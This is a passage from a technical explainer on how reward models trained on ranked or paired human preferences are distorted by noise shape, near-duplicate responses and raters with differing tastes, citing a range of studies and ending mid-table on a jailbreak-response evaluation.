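Like Harville's formula, the best-of-3 fit gets the chances of winning exactly right and has all its error in second place. Its prediction there is off by nine percentage points. The list fit moves most of that error to the first stage. Its prediction for second place is off by less than two points, but it gives the poor response a 7.1% chance of coming first when the true figure is 4.7%.

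A reward model is used for its scores, so the gaps between scores matter more than the forecasts. The true gaps are equal. Fitting to pairs keeps them equal, fitting to lists makes the lower gap 7% smaller than the upper one, and fitting to winners alone makes it 32% larger. The general stretching of the gaps from 1 to about 1.19 is only a change of units, because logistic and normal noise have different natural scales. A developer can offset it by adjusting beta.

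The pair fit keeps the gaps equal because it treats the two ends of a ranking alike. Han and Xu showed that if every response has its own score, the pair fit makes each response's predicted average rank equal its actual average rank. With the pair fit, reading all the rankings from worst to best would only reverse the order of the scores. The list fit depends on the direction, and reading these rankings from worst to best would make the lower gap 1.19 and the upper one 1.11.

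In this example, normal noise distorts the scores only slightly unless the developer discards the lower ranks. Longer rankings could distort the scores more under the list loss, because they have more stages and the scale kept falling from one stage to the next in Yan and Yoo's simulations. Unequal spacing between the scores would also change the figures.

A developer can check whether rankings follow Plackett-Luce by training on them twice, once with a pair-based loss and once with a list-based loss. If the rankings do follow it, the two sets of scores should agree apart from sampling error, so a larger difference is evidence against the model. In 2013, Azari Soufiani and colleagues found that the pair-based method was as accurate as the list-based one on rankings simulated from Plackett-Luce. On 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, the two sets of scores still differed as the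 data grew, and the researchers suggest that Plackett-Luce fits those rankings badly. They took their reference scores from the list-based fit, so the sushi experiment can't show which scores were closer to the truth.

The error in the three-response example is so small that a likelihood-ratio test of Plackett-Luce would need about 570 rankings of those same three responses to have an 80% chance of detecting the normal noise. Preference datasets usually have one ranking per set of responses, so the developer would have to pool evidence across many prompts.

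### When the order of the scores survives

Some uses of a reward model, such as picking the best of several responses, depend only on the order of the scores. That order is often right even when the model assumes the wrong noise shape. Azari Soufiani and colleagues proved that if the noise has no upper or lower limit, the chance that response A beats response B always rises as A's true score increases relative to B's. If both responses have the same noise distribution, that chance is one half when their true scores are equal. The response with the higher true score therefore wins more than half the time, whether the noise is Gumbel, normal or something else.

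Training on pairs preserves the true order of the responses if each one is compared with the same others equally often. If A is truly better than B, it beats B more than half the time and beats every other response more often than B does, so A has the better average rank. The model fitted to the pairs reproduces these average ranks, which requires giving A the higher score.

For normal noise, the list fit also preserves the order. Swapping A and B in any ranking that has A above B makes the ranking less probable, because A is better. If the list fit gave B the higher score, exchanging the two scores would raise the probability of the more common ranking in each pair of rankings that differ only by this swap, so the original scores could not have been the best fit.

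Bradley-Terry can rank responses in the wrong order when raters compare them with different opponents. Suppose B's true score is 2 above that of a reference response R, and raters compare B with R directly. A's true score is 2.02 above R's, but raters compare A only with M, a response whose true score is halfway between A's and R's, and then compare M with R. With normal noise, the log-odds are 2.46 for B against R, 1.17 for A against M, and 1.17 for M against R. The last two together put A only 2.33 above R, so Bradley-Terry ranks A below B even though A is better. It would do so until A's true lead over R reached about 2.13.

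When a rater ranks all K responses to a prompt and the developer uses every pair, each response is compared with all the others. But many datasets have just one pair per prompt. The reward model then connects responses to different prompts only through features of their text, which makes indirect chains like the one from A to R more likely to matter. A reward model also can't always fit each response's score separately, so it can rank responses in the wrong order even when the formula would allow the right one.

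A more serious problem arises when some responses are noisier than others. Suppose three responses have independent, normally distributed noise in their scores. Two steady responses each have an average score of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The third is riskier, perhaps because it opens with a joke, and has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Each steady response beats the risky one 53.9% of the time, yet the risky one comes first in 40.7% of rankings, compared with 29.7% for each steady one. It also comes last in 48.4%.

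| Loss | Risky response's score minus a steady response's score |
|---|---|
| Pair | −0.15 |
| List | −0.32 |
| Best of 3 | +0.32 |

The best-of-3 loss ranks the risky response first because it counts that response's frequent wins but not its frequent last places. The list loss gets the order right, but its score gap is about twice as large as the pair loss's. As the four-response example showed, the list loss is especially sensitive to responses that come last.

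With symmetric noise, pairwise comparisons still give the right order even when some responses have more noise than others. If the noise is lopsided, they can give the wrong order. Suppose 90% of raters judge a response to be 0.2 better than its rival, while the other 10% notice a serious mistake and judge it 5 worse. On average it is 0.32 worse, yet it wins 90% of the comparisons. The developer can't detect this problem from comparisons of those two responses alone, whatever curve they fit.

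### Measured comparisons of list and pair training

In theory, the list loss has a small advantage if Plackett-Luce is right, while the pair loss gives somewhat more accurate score gaps in the example with normal noise. Experiments with both losses have not shown either to be clearly better.

In August 2026, Katkuri and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of the list loss and the pair loss on a simulated robot arm. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, ranked three, four or five images of the robot by how far it had progressed in a task. They trained one reward model on these rankings with each loss, keeping the ranking sizes and number of queries the same. They then used each reward model to train the robot with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The table gives the average success rates over five runs, with the list loss first.

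| Task | Three images | Four images | Five images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 74% / 83% | 86% / 84% | 81% / 89% |
| Close a door | 40% / 44% | 48% / 52% | 54% / 47% |
| Press a button | 22% / 36% | 41% / 45% | 26% / 7% |

The list loss did better in three of the nine comparisons, and the averages over all nine are 52% for lists and 54% for pairs. The largest gap in favour of lists, 26% to 7% for pressing a button with five images, had a p-value of 0.045, which rose to 0.405 after correcting for the nine comparisons. Katkuri and colleagues cautiously suggest that keeping the whole ranking may help when it contains more candidates. The other two tasks give little support for this, since with five images lists did worse at opening the drawer and only slightly better at closing the door.

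The experiment could have missed a substantial difference, because some of the averages have standard errors of about 20 percentage points. The amount of preference data also seems to have made little difference to success. A third reward model learned from only four pairs in each round of training, whereas four rankings of five images imply 40. Its success rates were 89%, 39% and 38%, or 55% on average. If ten times as many comparisons didn't visibly help, a small difference in how efficiently the losses use them would be hard to detect.

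Katkuri and colleagues also review earlier work, which has mixed results. Lee, Yi and Oh found that splitting rankings into pairs was faster to compute and performed better in practice than the Plackett-Luce loss on the same rankings. Xu and Kankanhalli studied almost certain preferences, where a small change in one comparison can greatly change the predictions for others. They proved that Plackett-Luce is less sensitive to such changes than Bradley-Terry, although both models are sensitive to them.

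In the closest test on language models, Yang and colleagues tuned Llama 2 7B on programming questions from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer websites, comparing DPO with the pair loss to DPO with the list loss. PrefHit and PrefRecall are the paper's own measures of how well a model matches people's preferences, and BLEU measures how much its wording overlaps with a reference answer.

| Training | PrefHit | PrefRecall | Reward-model score | BLEU |
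|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.2428 | 0.8125 | 0.1738 | 0.1364 |
| DPO, pair loss | 0.2500 | 0.8125 | 0.1728 | 0.1363 |
| DPO, list loss | 0.2572 | 0.8067 | 0.1700 | 0.1348 |

Yang and colleagues conclude from the PrefHit column that training on lists outperforms training on pairs. The difference is less than one percentage point, and the list loss did slightly worse on the other three measures. Neither form of DPO changed the model much after supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate good answers, so the two losses had little chance to produce different results.

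A more informative experiment would simulate the rankings. A developer could treat an existing reward model's scores as the truth, add normal or Gumbel noise, and train new reward models on the resulting rankings with each loss. Comparing the fitted scores with the known ones would show how much of the error comes from the noise shape, which a developer can't learn from success rates or human preferences.

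## Near-duplicate responses

Assuming the wrong shape for the noise mostly changes the gaps between a reward model's scores, but near-duplicate responses can put the scores in the wrong order. They violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) much more severely than normally distributed noise does.

### Buses and paraphrases

The standard example comes from transport economics. Half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then paints half of its buses blue. Nobody cares about the colour, so half of the commuters should still drive, and a quarter should ride on each colour of bus. IIA rules this out because it requires the odds between the car and the red bus to stay at 1 to 1. The two colours of bus are equally popular, so each of the three options must get a third of the commuters. A model that satisfies IIA therefore predicts that a third of the drivers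 will switch to the bus after the repainting.

Suppose that 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. A developer shows them two paraphrases of A (A1 and A2) together with B and asks for the best response. Raters who like A have no reason to prefer either paraphrase, so A1 and A2 get 30% each and B gets 40%. B is the most popular response even though most raters prefer A. A reward model trained on these choices scores B above each paraphrase by log(4/3) = 0.29. If the raters had compared only A1 and B, A1 would have scored above B by log(3/2) = 0.41.

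The Plackett-Luce model also mispredicts the lower places. A rater who puts A1 first will put A2 second, but with these first-choice shares the model gives A2 only a 0.3 / 0.7 = 43% chance of coming second. The race forecaster's remedy, a discount exponent below one, moves that figure towards 50% but can never bring it near 100%.

### Opinions that paraphrases share

The cause is uneven correlation. Luck that affects all competitors equally cancels out, as it did for running times. But here a rater's opinion of A1 also applies to A2 and not to B.

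To see how much overlap matters, let all three responses have the same average score and normal noise of equal spread. B's noise is independent, and the noise of the two paraphrases has correlation ρ. B comes first if it beats both paraphrases, which has probability

1/4 + arcsin((1 + ρ)/2) / (2π)

| Correlation between the paraphrases | B comes first | Each paraphrase comes first |
|---|---|---|
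| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.385 | 0.308 |
| 0.9 | 0.449 | 0.275 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

Every pair in this table is an even match, so training on separate pairs would correctly give all three responses the same score. With a correlation of 0.9, training on first choices would score B 0.49 higher than the other two. This error grows smoothly with the correlation, so deleting exact copies removes only the case in the last row.

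Race records provide little evidence about near-duplicates. No two horses are as alike as two paraphrases, and Lo and Bacon-Shone found only weak signs that some pairs of horses are more correlated than others.

### The same paraphrases under three losses

The direction of the error depends on the loss. Suppose again that 60% of raters prefer A and 40% prefer B, and that raters rank paraphrases of the same answer in random order. The table gives A's score minus B's after training on unlimited complete rankings. The correct difference is 0.41.

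| Responses in each ranking | Best-of-K loss | List loss | Pair loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One A, one B | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Two A, one B | −0.29 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| One A, two B | 1.10 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| One A, four B | 1.79 | −0.08 | 0.41 |

The best-of-K loss lowers the score of whichever answer has more paraphrases, because its supporters split their first choices, while the list loss raises that answer's score. A rater who prefers B ranks all four versions of B above A, which the list loss counts as four defeats in a row for A, whereas a rater who prefers A gives A only one win. This is enough to put B ahead even though 60% of the raters prefer A.

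The pair loss gets every row right because A wins 60% of its comparisons with each version of B, however many versions there are. This holds only when there are two distinct answers.

### Choosing one favourite from three or more

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) examines how vote-splitting affects the tuned language model. The paper assumes two kinds of response and two types of rater. Each rater likes one kind, is indifferent among responses of that kind, and picks one of them at random. The starting language model generates every set of responses, and raters name only their favourite.

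The first two training methods they studied are a reward model followed by tuning, and DPO. Both fail only when raters choose from three or more responses. The failure comes from sets that contain both kinds of response, since the other sets reveal nothing about which kind a rater prefers. Let K be the number of responses in a set and q the chance that the starting model writes one of the more popular kind. Among the mixed sets, the popular kind makes up an average share of

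F = (q − q^K) / (1 − q^K − (1 − q)^K)

F is how often raters would pick the popular kind if they picked at random from the mixed sets. When the fraction of raters who like the popular kind is below F, it wins less often than it would by chance, and the reward model gives it the lower score. A mixed pair always has one response of each kind, so F is one half and the majority's favourite gets the higher score.

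In the simulations, 60% of raters liked the first kind, and the starting model wrote it 80% of the time. There were 10 possible responses of the first kind and 100 of the second. With pairs and enough data, both methods produced language models that consistently wrote the kind most raters liked, but with larger sets the models consistently wrote the other kind. The formula puts the threshold F at exactly 0.60 for three responses and 0.663 for four, so in this setting 60% support is on the boundary with three responses and too low with four.

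A better starting model can therefore lead to a worse tuned one. If the starting model wrote the popular kind of response only half the time, F would be one half for sets of any size, and 60% support would be enough. When it writes the popular kind 80% of the time, those responses mostly compete with one another.

The less popular kind of response takes over completely partly because of how Xu and colleagues set up the tuning. In their formula, the reward's weight grows with the dataset while the KL penalty stays fixed, so even a tiny lead in score eventually determines which kind the model gives. If the penalty grew at the same rate as the reward, a small error in the scores would shift the model's responses by a limited amount.

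A test on real text gave the same reversal in the scores. Xu and colleagues used the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" and sampled responses from GPT-3.5, which tended to be short, and GPT-4, which tended to be more informative. GPT-4 also simulated the raters. It was told to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time, and it chose a GPT-4 response in about 70% of cases whether a set contained two responses or four.

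They trained a small reward model on 800 pairs and on 800 sets of four. Each pair had one response from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4, and each set of four had one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. After training on pairs, the reward model picked the preferred response in about 70% of test pairs and almost always scored GPT-4's response higher. After training on sets of four, its accuracy fell below 50%, and it tended to score GPT-3.5's response higher. This is predictable because the single GPT-3.5 response gets 30% of the choices, while the three GPT-4 responses split the other 70% and get about 23% each.

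The experiment shows that the error persists in a neural network that reads the text, but it used one prompt, simulated raters, and a three-to-one mix that favors the argument. Xu and colleagues report similar results with other prompts.

They also suggest that turning each choice into several pairwise comparisons might be more robust. That works only if raters have ranked the remaining responses. Suppose the developer knows only the winner and pairs it with each loser. With three GPT-4 responses and one from GPT-3.5, each choice of a GPT-4 response counts as one win over GPT-3.5, while each choice of the GPT-3.5 response counts as three wins over GPT-4. GPT-3.5 then wins 0.9 / 1.6 = 56% of these comparisons, and the fitted gap is still 0.25 in its favour. This method recovers the true scores when raters follow the Plackett-Luce model, but not in this case.

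### Failures that need only pairs

Two other methods that Xu and colleagues studied fail even when raters compare two responses at a time. Inclusive learning aims to make a language model reflect the whole range of raters' preferences, and it uses the logarithm of a response's probability as its score. If 60% of raters prefer the first kind of response, each response of that kind should end up 1.5 times as probable as each response of the second kind. With 10 responses of the first kind and m of the second, the first kind's total probability is

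(10 × 1.5) / (10 × 1.5 + m) = 15 / (15 + m)

This is the intended 60% when m is 10 but only 13% when m is 100. Xu and colleagues prove that sequence likelihood calibration, which trains the language model to give preferred responses a higher probability by a set margin, has the same fault. They expect both methods to favour long answers, because a thousand-word answer has far more possible wordings than a ten-word one. DPO avoids the problem when trained on pairs because it scores a response by the ratio of its tuned probability to its starting probability, so the number of wordings cancels out.

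Ordinary reward models trained on pairs have a different weakness. As the previous section showed, they order responses by how well each does on average against the others, which voting theorists call the Borda score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that near-duplicates change the mix of candidates and therefore the averages.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives an example with three groups of raters. From best to worst, 40% of raters rank the responses A, B, C, 30% rank them C, A, B, and 30% rank them B, C, A. Each rater's choices contain some Bradley-Terry noise. The table gives each response's chance of beating each of the others, and its average chance of winning with one and with two copies of C. A response counts as winning half the time against itself or its copy.

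| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average, one C | Average, two Cs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

When C appears only once, A has the highest average and gets the highest score. B usually beats C and A usually loses to it, so adding a copy of C gives B the highest score, even though no rater has changed their mind about A or B.

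These preferences form a rock-paper-scissors cycle, but duplicates can change the ranking without one. Suppose A beats B 56% of the time and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 68% of the time. A is favored against both other responses, and with one C it also has the highest average win rate. Adding a second C puts B ahead. This reversal requires a violation of Bradley-Terry. If a single set of scores reproduced every pairwise probability exactly, those scores would remain the best fit however many copies the developer added. Normal noise produces pairwise probabilities so close to Bradley-Terry's that duplicates should do little harm in pairwise data. Larger departures can arise when raters disagree about what makes an answer good.

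Chatbot leaderboards can have the same weakness. According to *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), Elo ratings, which follow the Bradley-Terry model, are vulnerable to redundant entries.

### Giving near-duplicates less weight

Voting theorists call a rule independent of clones if adding a copy of a candidate can't change the winner, except from one copy to another. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) points out that any rule with this property would also have prevented the failure that Xu and colleagues describe. A developer therefore doesn't need a model that satisfies Luce's IIA to guard against duplicates.

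Procaccia and colleagues adapt the idea to reward models, where all the scores matter and responses are rarely exact copies. They represent each response as a point in space, for example with an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. A training method is robust to approximate clones if, for any set of responses and any tolerance δ, there is a distance ε that meets two conditions whenever the developer adds a response within ε of an existing one:

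- every existing response's score changes by at most δ
- the new response's score is within δ of the score of the response it resembles

The definition assumes enough comparisons to reveal the true pairwise probabilities. Otherwise a near-duplicate could supply useful new data, and the scores should change.

The standard method fails this test because, in the example with two copies of C, the scores change even though the distance between the copies is zero. Merging exact copies would fix that example, but not the case where the second C differs by one synonym.

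Their alternative, the weighted maximum-likelihood estimate, gives less weight to responses that have close neighbours. A response's weight, w, is the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. The method then minimizes

the sum over all pairs of −w_i w_j × P(i beats j) × log σ(s_i − s_j), plus (λ/2) × the sum of w_i s_i²

where λ sets the strength of a penalty that keeps the scores from growing too large.

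Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the weights with responses at three corners of a square. The two at opposite corners each get 0.375, and the one between them 0.25. If a fourth response is added near one of the opposite corners, it and its neighbour get 0.395 and 0.025, a total of 0.42. The other two weights fall slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. As the new response moves closer to its neighbour, these changes shrink towards zero. The weighted method ranks responses by weighted average win rates, so a near-duplicate shares its neighbour's influence and adds almost none. In the example with A, B and C, dividing C's weight between the two copies restores A to first place.

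The proof that the method is robust assumes that each rater's opinion changes only gradually as a response's embedding changes. Real text can break this assumption. Two descriptions of a medicine that differ only in the dose may have nearly the same embedding, so the method would treat the correct and the dangerous version as near-duplicates. The weights also don't correct for vote-splitting. If raters chose A1, A2 or B from a single set, the resulting pairs understate support for A however they are weighted.

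The experiment mirrors the theoretical example. GPT-4o mini wrote short descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance, and simulated three groups of raters with the same cyclical preferences as in the example. A second dataset added descriptions focused on restaurants, which closely resemble the ones about food. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons, and Procaccia and colleagues averaged the scores over 20 training runs.

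With the standard method, romance had the highest average score in the first dataset and art in the second. With the weighted method, the average scores for the three topics were about the same in both datasets. Each response appeared in only one comparison, as in much real preference data, so the weighted method worked without the repeated comparisons that the theory assumes. But the prompts forced every description into a topic, and the raters' preferences came from the example in which clones change the winner, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary datasets need the correction.

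The weights are also hard to compute well. Procaccia and colleagues had to decide which points count as possible responses. They first chose a cube with up to 1,500 dimensions, which includes many points that don't correspond to any sensible text. When they chose a set of points closer to the real responses, romance still ranked first in both datasets. They estimated the weights from 100,000 random points, or about 50 for each of the roughly 2,000 responses, so the individual weights are imprecise.

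### How alike the responses to one prompt are

Near-duplicates seem likely in preference data because developers usually draw several responses from a language model that tends to answer in the same few ways. Tuning can make the next round of responses even more alike. According to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025), tuning can produce a model that picks the same one of two synonyms nearly every time, even if people barely care which one a sentence uses.

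Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, drew 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They measured the similarity of two responses by the angle between their embeddings, with identical texts scoring 1. For 79% of model-prompt pairs, the average similarity among responses exceeded 0.8. Mixing models would reduce the similarity only somewhat, because responses from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82.

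Two responses with a similarity of 0.8 can still express different ideas. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, compared pairs of responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. A rater could easily like one response in such a pair and dislike the other. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so they do include some real repetition.

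Counting shared ideas comes closer to measuring what matters to a rater. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and had another model label what each compared time to. In 80.5% of them, it was a river. That is close to the 80% share that Xu and colleagues assumed for the popular kind of response, but time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics tested. Across all twelve, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the responses that the labelling model could classify. If a developer drew four responses independently at that rate, the most common idea would appear in two or three of the four about 60% of the time, and votes would split in those sets. The estimate is rough, because two responses with the same idea may still differ in ways that raters care about, and metaphors leave more room for variety than many prompts do.

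*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) measures the values expressed in sets of four responses, the largest sets that raters usually see, rather than how similar the texts are. When a model wrote the four independently, on average only 15% of the sets contained a response that reflected traditional values, and 30% contained one that emphasised economic and physical security. Asking one model to write four responses together that represent diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%. This approach reduces repetition before raters see the responses, so it needs no change to the loss.

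Zhang and colleagues used it to build a public dataset of more than 233,000 comparisons, in which raters pick one favourite from four responses. Vote-splitting occurs in this format, although the varied responses should make it less common. Published reward models mostly train on pairs, where near-duplicates do harm only if the Bradley-Terry model is already wrong.

None of these studies measures how often naturally occurring near-duplicates change a reward model's scores, and Procaccia and colleagues leave the question to future research. A developer could measure it by showing some raters one response for each distinct answer and other raters the full set with its repetitions, using the same prompts, and then training a reward model on each group's choices. If the two models ranked the answers differently, the repetitions would be the likely cause.

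## Raters who want different things

A group of raters can violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) even when every member obeys it. This can happen whenever raters have different tastes, even if no two responses are near-duplicates.

### Two groups that each obey IIA

Suppose a language model writes a long answer (A), a medium-length answer (B) and a short answer (C) to a legal question. Half of the raters like detail and half like brevity. Each group's rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, with weights for A, B and C of 6, 3 and 1 in the first group and 1, 3 and 6 in the second.

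| Raters | Choose A | Choose B | Choose C | Choose A over B when C is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like detail | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.667 |
| Like brevity | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.250 |
| Both groups pooled | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.458 |

The odds of A over B are 2 to 1 among raters who like detail and 1 to 3 among those who like brevity, whether or not C is available. In the pooled data, A leads B by 7 to 6 when C is available and trails by 11 to 13 when it isn't. The pooled odds change because more of the raters who like brevity choose C. With C available, 90% of the raters who like detail choose A or B, but only 40% of those who like brevity do. Without C, the other 60% of the raters who like brevity also choose between A and B, and three quarters of them pick B.

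The predictions for lower places are also wrong. A rater who puts A first probably likes detail and so prefers B to C, and B comes second in 69% of the rankings where A is first. Harville's formula, applied to the pooled first choices, predicts 46%. As with near-duplicates, a discount exponent can only move that prediction towards 50%.

Pairwise data give no sign of any of this. In the pooled pairs, B beats A and C 54.2% of the time each, and A and C are level. A single set of scores, with B 0.17 above the other two, reproduces those figures exactly. However many pairs a developer collected, Bradley-Terry would fit them perfectly. The scores still depend on the loss:

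| Loss | B's score minus A's |
|---|---|
| Pair | +0.17 |
| List | +0.25 |
| Best of 3 | −0.15 |

B is the compromise, which few raters put first or last. It gets the highest score from training on pairs or lists but the lowest from training on first choices.

### What one score learns from pooled pairs

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's judgement but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the rater's identity and, if the developer merges data collected under different instructions, the instruction the rater was following. They proved that when hidden context exists, Bradley-Terry training orders responses by Borda count, which is a response's average chance of beating the others.

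Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose every response has its own score, the data are unlimited and raters compare every pair equally often. The pair loss is lowest where its slope with respect to each score is zero, which means that for every response i:

sum over j of σ(s_i − s_j) = sum over j of P(i beats j)

The left side of the equation is the predicted average number of wins and the right side is the actual average. The two match, just as the average ranks did in Han and Xu's result. The left side is larger for a response with a higher score, so the responses must have the same order by score as by average win rate. The equation goes back to Zermelo, who assumed that Bradley-Terry was true, but the conclusion about the order doesn't need that assumption.

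A Borda count does not measure how strongly raters prefer one response to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda count equals the share of responses that a rater likes less, averaged over raters. A rater's favorite response therefore counts the same whether the rater needs it badly or only slightly prefers it to the others.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose including the information lowers the benefit by one point for 80% of users and raises it by 20 points for the other 20%. The average benefit rises by 3.2 points, but the answer with the information loses 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model learns to give it a lower score.

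The scores do rank responses by average benefit if raters' departures from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every response, which is consistent with the earlier results on when scores keep the correct order. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no deterministic method can always recover that order from comparisons alone.

Real reward models also have less freedom than the proof assumes, because all their scores come from one set of parameters. Micha (2025) reports in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that Bradley-Terry training with a linear reward can rank one response above another even when every rater prefers the second. Halpern and colleagues explain that the same parameters have to fit all the comparisons at once, so many other comparisons can outweigh a unanimous one. This result doesn't show that the failure is common, and a network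 that learns its own features has more freedom to avoid it.

### A majority's choice that loses

The Pell Grant case goes wrong because the majority gets its way, but the Borda count can also overrule a majority. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Red beats green in all five rankings and blue in two, so its Borda count is seven. Blue beats each of the others in three rankings, so its count is six, and green's is two. Red has the highest count even though 60% of the group rank blue first. A reward model trained on equal numbers of comparisons of each pair scores red 0.30 above blue and predicts that red will beat blue 58% of the time, but red does so only 40% of the time.

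If the group had compared only red and blue, blue would have scored higher. Adding green reverses the order, which Maura-Rivero and colleagues call a violation of IIA, meaning Arrow's condition from voting theory, not Luce's. Arrow's condition concerns changes in people's rankings of a fixed set of options, and the example violates that too. If the two people who like red moved green from second place to last, blue would beat red eight to seven, although nobody would have changed their mind about red and blue.

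A trained Bradley-Terry reward model always satisfies Luce's condition. Its scores are fixed, so the odds it implies between red and blue stay at 1.36 to 1 whether or not green is available. Training violates Arrow's condition, because comparisons with green help determine the scores for red and blue. Xu and colleagues correctly object that reward models satisfy Luce's version of IIA when raters don't, while Maura-Rivero and colleagues correctly object that reward-model training violates Arrow's version.

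Red isn't obviously the wrong answer, because everyone in the group ranks it first or second, while 40% rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over the support of a narrower majority, and mention the classic complaint that this rewards bland options. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this tendency may help explain why some models feel like "the safe average".

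A stronger objection is that the winner depends on which responses the developer samples. If each pair consists of two independent draws, red scores above blue only when green makes up more than 20% of the draws, even though the raters' opinions don't change with green's share. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that pooled comparisons don't reveal a neutral human preference, because the score also reflects the sampling scheme and the loss.

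Siththaranjan and colleagues note that a Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If two of the three people who like blue claimed to prefer green to red, red's total would drop to five and blue would win.

Many developers avoid the Borda count, perhaps unintentionally, by taking a majority vote on each pair before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, the model then ranks responses by how many of these votes they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. This rule puts blue first, with two wins to red's one. However, it treats a 51% majority the same as a unanimous one.

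### How much a single score can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how bad pooling can get. In their model, each rater gets a benefit between 0 and 1 from every response and chooses between responses according to Bradley-Terry, with a score gap equal to k times the difference in benefit. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit the method delivers, in the worst case over all populations.

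Some loss is unavoidable if each rater compares only one pair of responses. Let k be 4.6, so that a rater picks the worst possible response over the best possible one 1% of the time. Suppose 10.5% of raters value response A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other response at 0.05. The few strong preferences for A balance the many weak preferences against it, so every pair splits evenly. No method can find A from these comparisons, even though A is worth 0.105 on average and each of the others only 0.045.

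At this value of k, every method has a distortion of at least about 2.34 when each rater supplies one comparison. Nash learning, which replaces the reward model with a model of pairwise preferences, achieves this lower bound, so it guarantees at least 43% of the best possible average benefit. Gölz and colleagues proved that the guarantee for a single Bradley-Terry score without a KL penalty is between 18% and 43%. As k grows, the single score's distortion becomes at least twice that of Nash learning.

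The gap can be much larger if the tuned model has to stay near its starting distribution. The single score's distortion can then grow exponentially with k, and it has no upper bound if the developer chooses the two responses in a pair together instead of drawing them independently. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same problem because it fits the same scores. These are worst cases, in which Gölz and colleagues chose the population and the sampling to make the distortion as large as possible. The distortion on an ordinary dataset could be far smaller.

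### Separate scores for separate groups

The most direct remedy is to train several reward models, each representing some of the raters. Developers can group raters by background or by patterns in their choices. Low-rank reward modelling, a version that needs fewer resources, trains a few scoring functions on one shared network and gives each rater a personal set of weights on them. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) builds on this method and applies a voting rule to the personal scores.

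Some evidence suggests that personal scores fit raters better. *PEBS* (2026) studies raters who use a 0 to 100 scale differently when scoring responses, and it corrects the scores for each rater. It reports that one pooled reward model is less accurate for individual raters even when its overall accuracy is high. Predicting a rater's scores less accurately does not necessarily mean that the tuned model serves anyone worse.

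A developer who wants to separate the groups needs to know which judgements came from the same person. In the example with A, B and C, one set of scores already fits the pooled pairs perfectly, so anonymous pairs contain no evidence of a second group. Full rankings do contain such evidence, because 78% of raters who prefer A to C also prefer B to C, whereas a single Plackett-Luce model with scores fitted to the pairs would predict 71%. Halpern and colleagues review results showing that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the mix of rater types, and that best-of-three choices can also identify it. A developer loses this information by splitting rankings into pairs without recording which rater each pair came from.

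After finding the groups, the developer still has to decide what the language model should do. Averaging the two groups' scores puts B 0.20 ahead of A and C, but that assumes a one-point difference means the same to both groups. The alternatives include choosing the response whose lowest group score is highest, showing several responses, or matching the model to each user. Halpern and colleagues warn that matching can reinforce what people already believe. It also leaves each group's model with fewer judgements to learn from.

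### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues keep one reward model but have it output a distribution of scores for each response. In one version, response i has a mean μ_i and a standard deviation d_i, and its chance of beating j is

Φ((μ_i − μ_j) / √(d_i² + d_j²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version, called categorical, gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. A wide spread suggests that something missing from the input is affecting the judgements.

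They tested this on a public dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. Pooling the halves hides which standard applied to each comparison. They then gave each reward model pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The cautious versions of the reward models use a response's 1st-percentile score instead of its mean.

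| Reward model | Training data | Scores the harmful response higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
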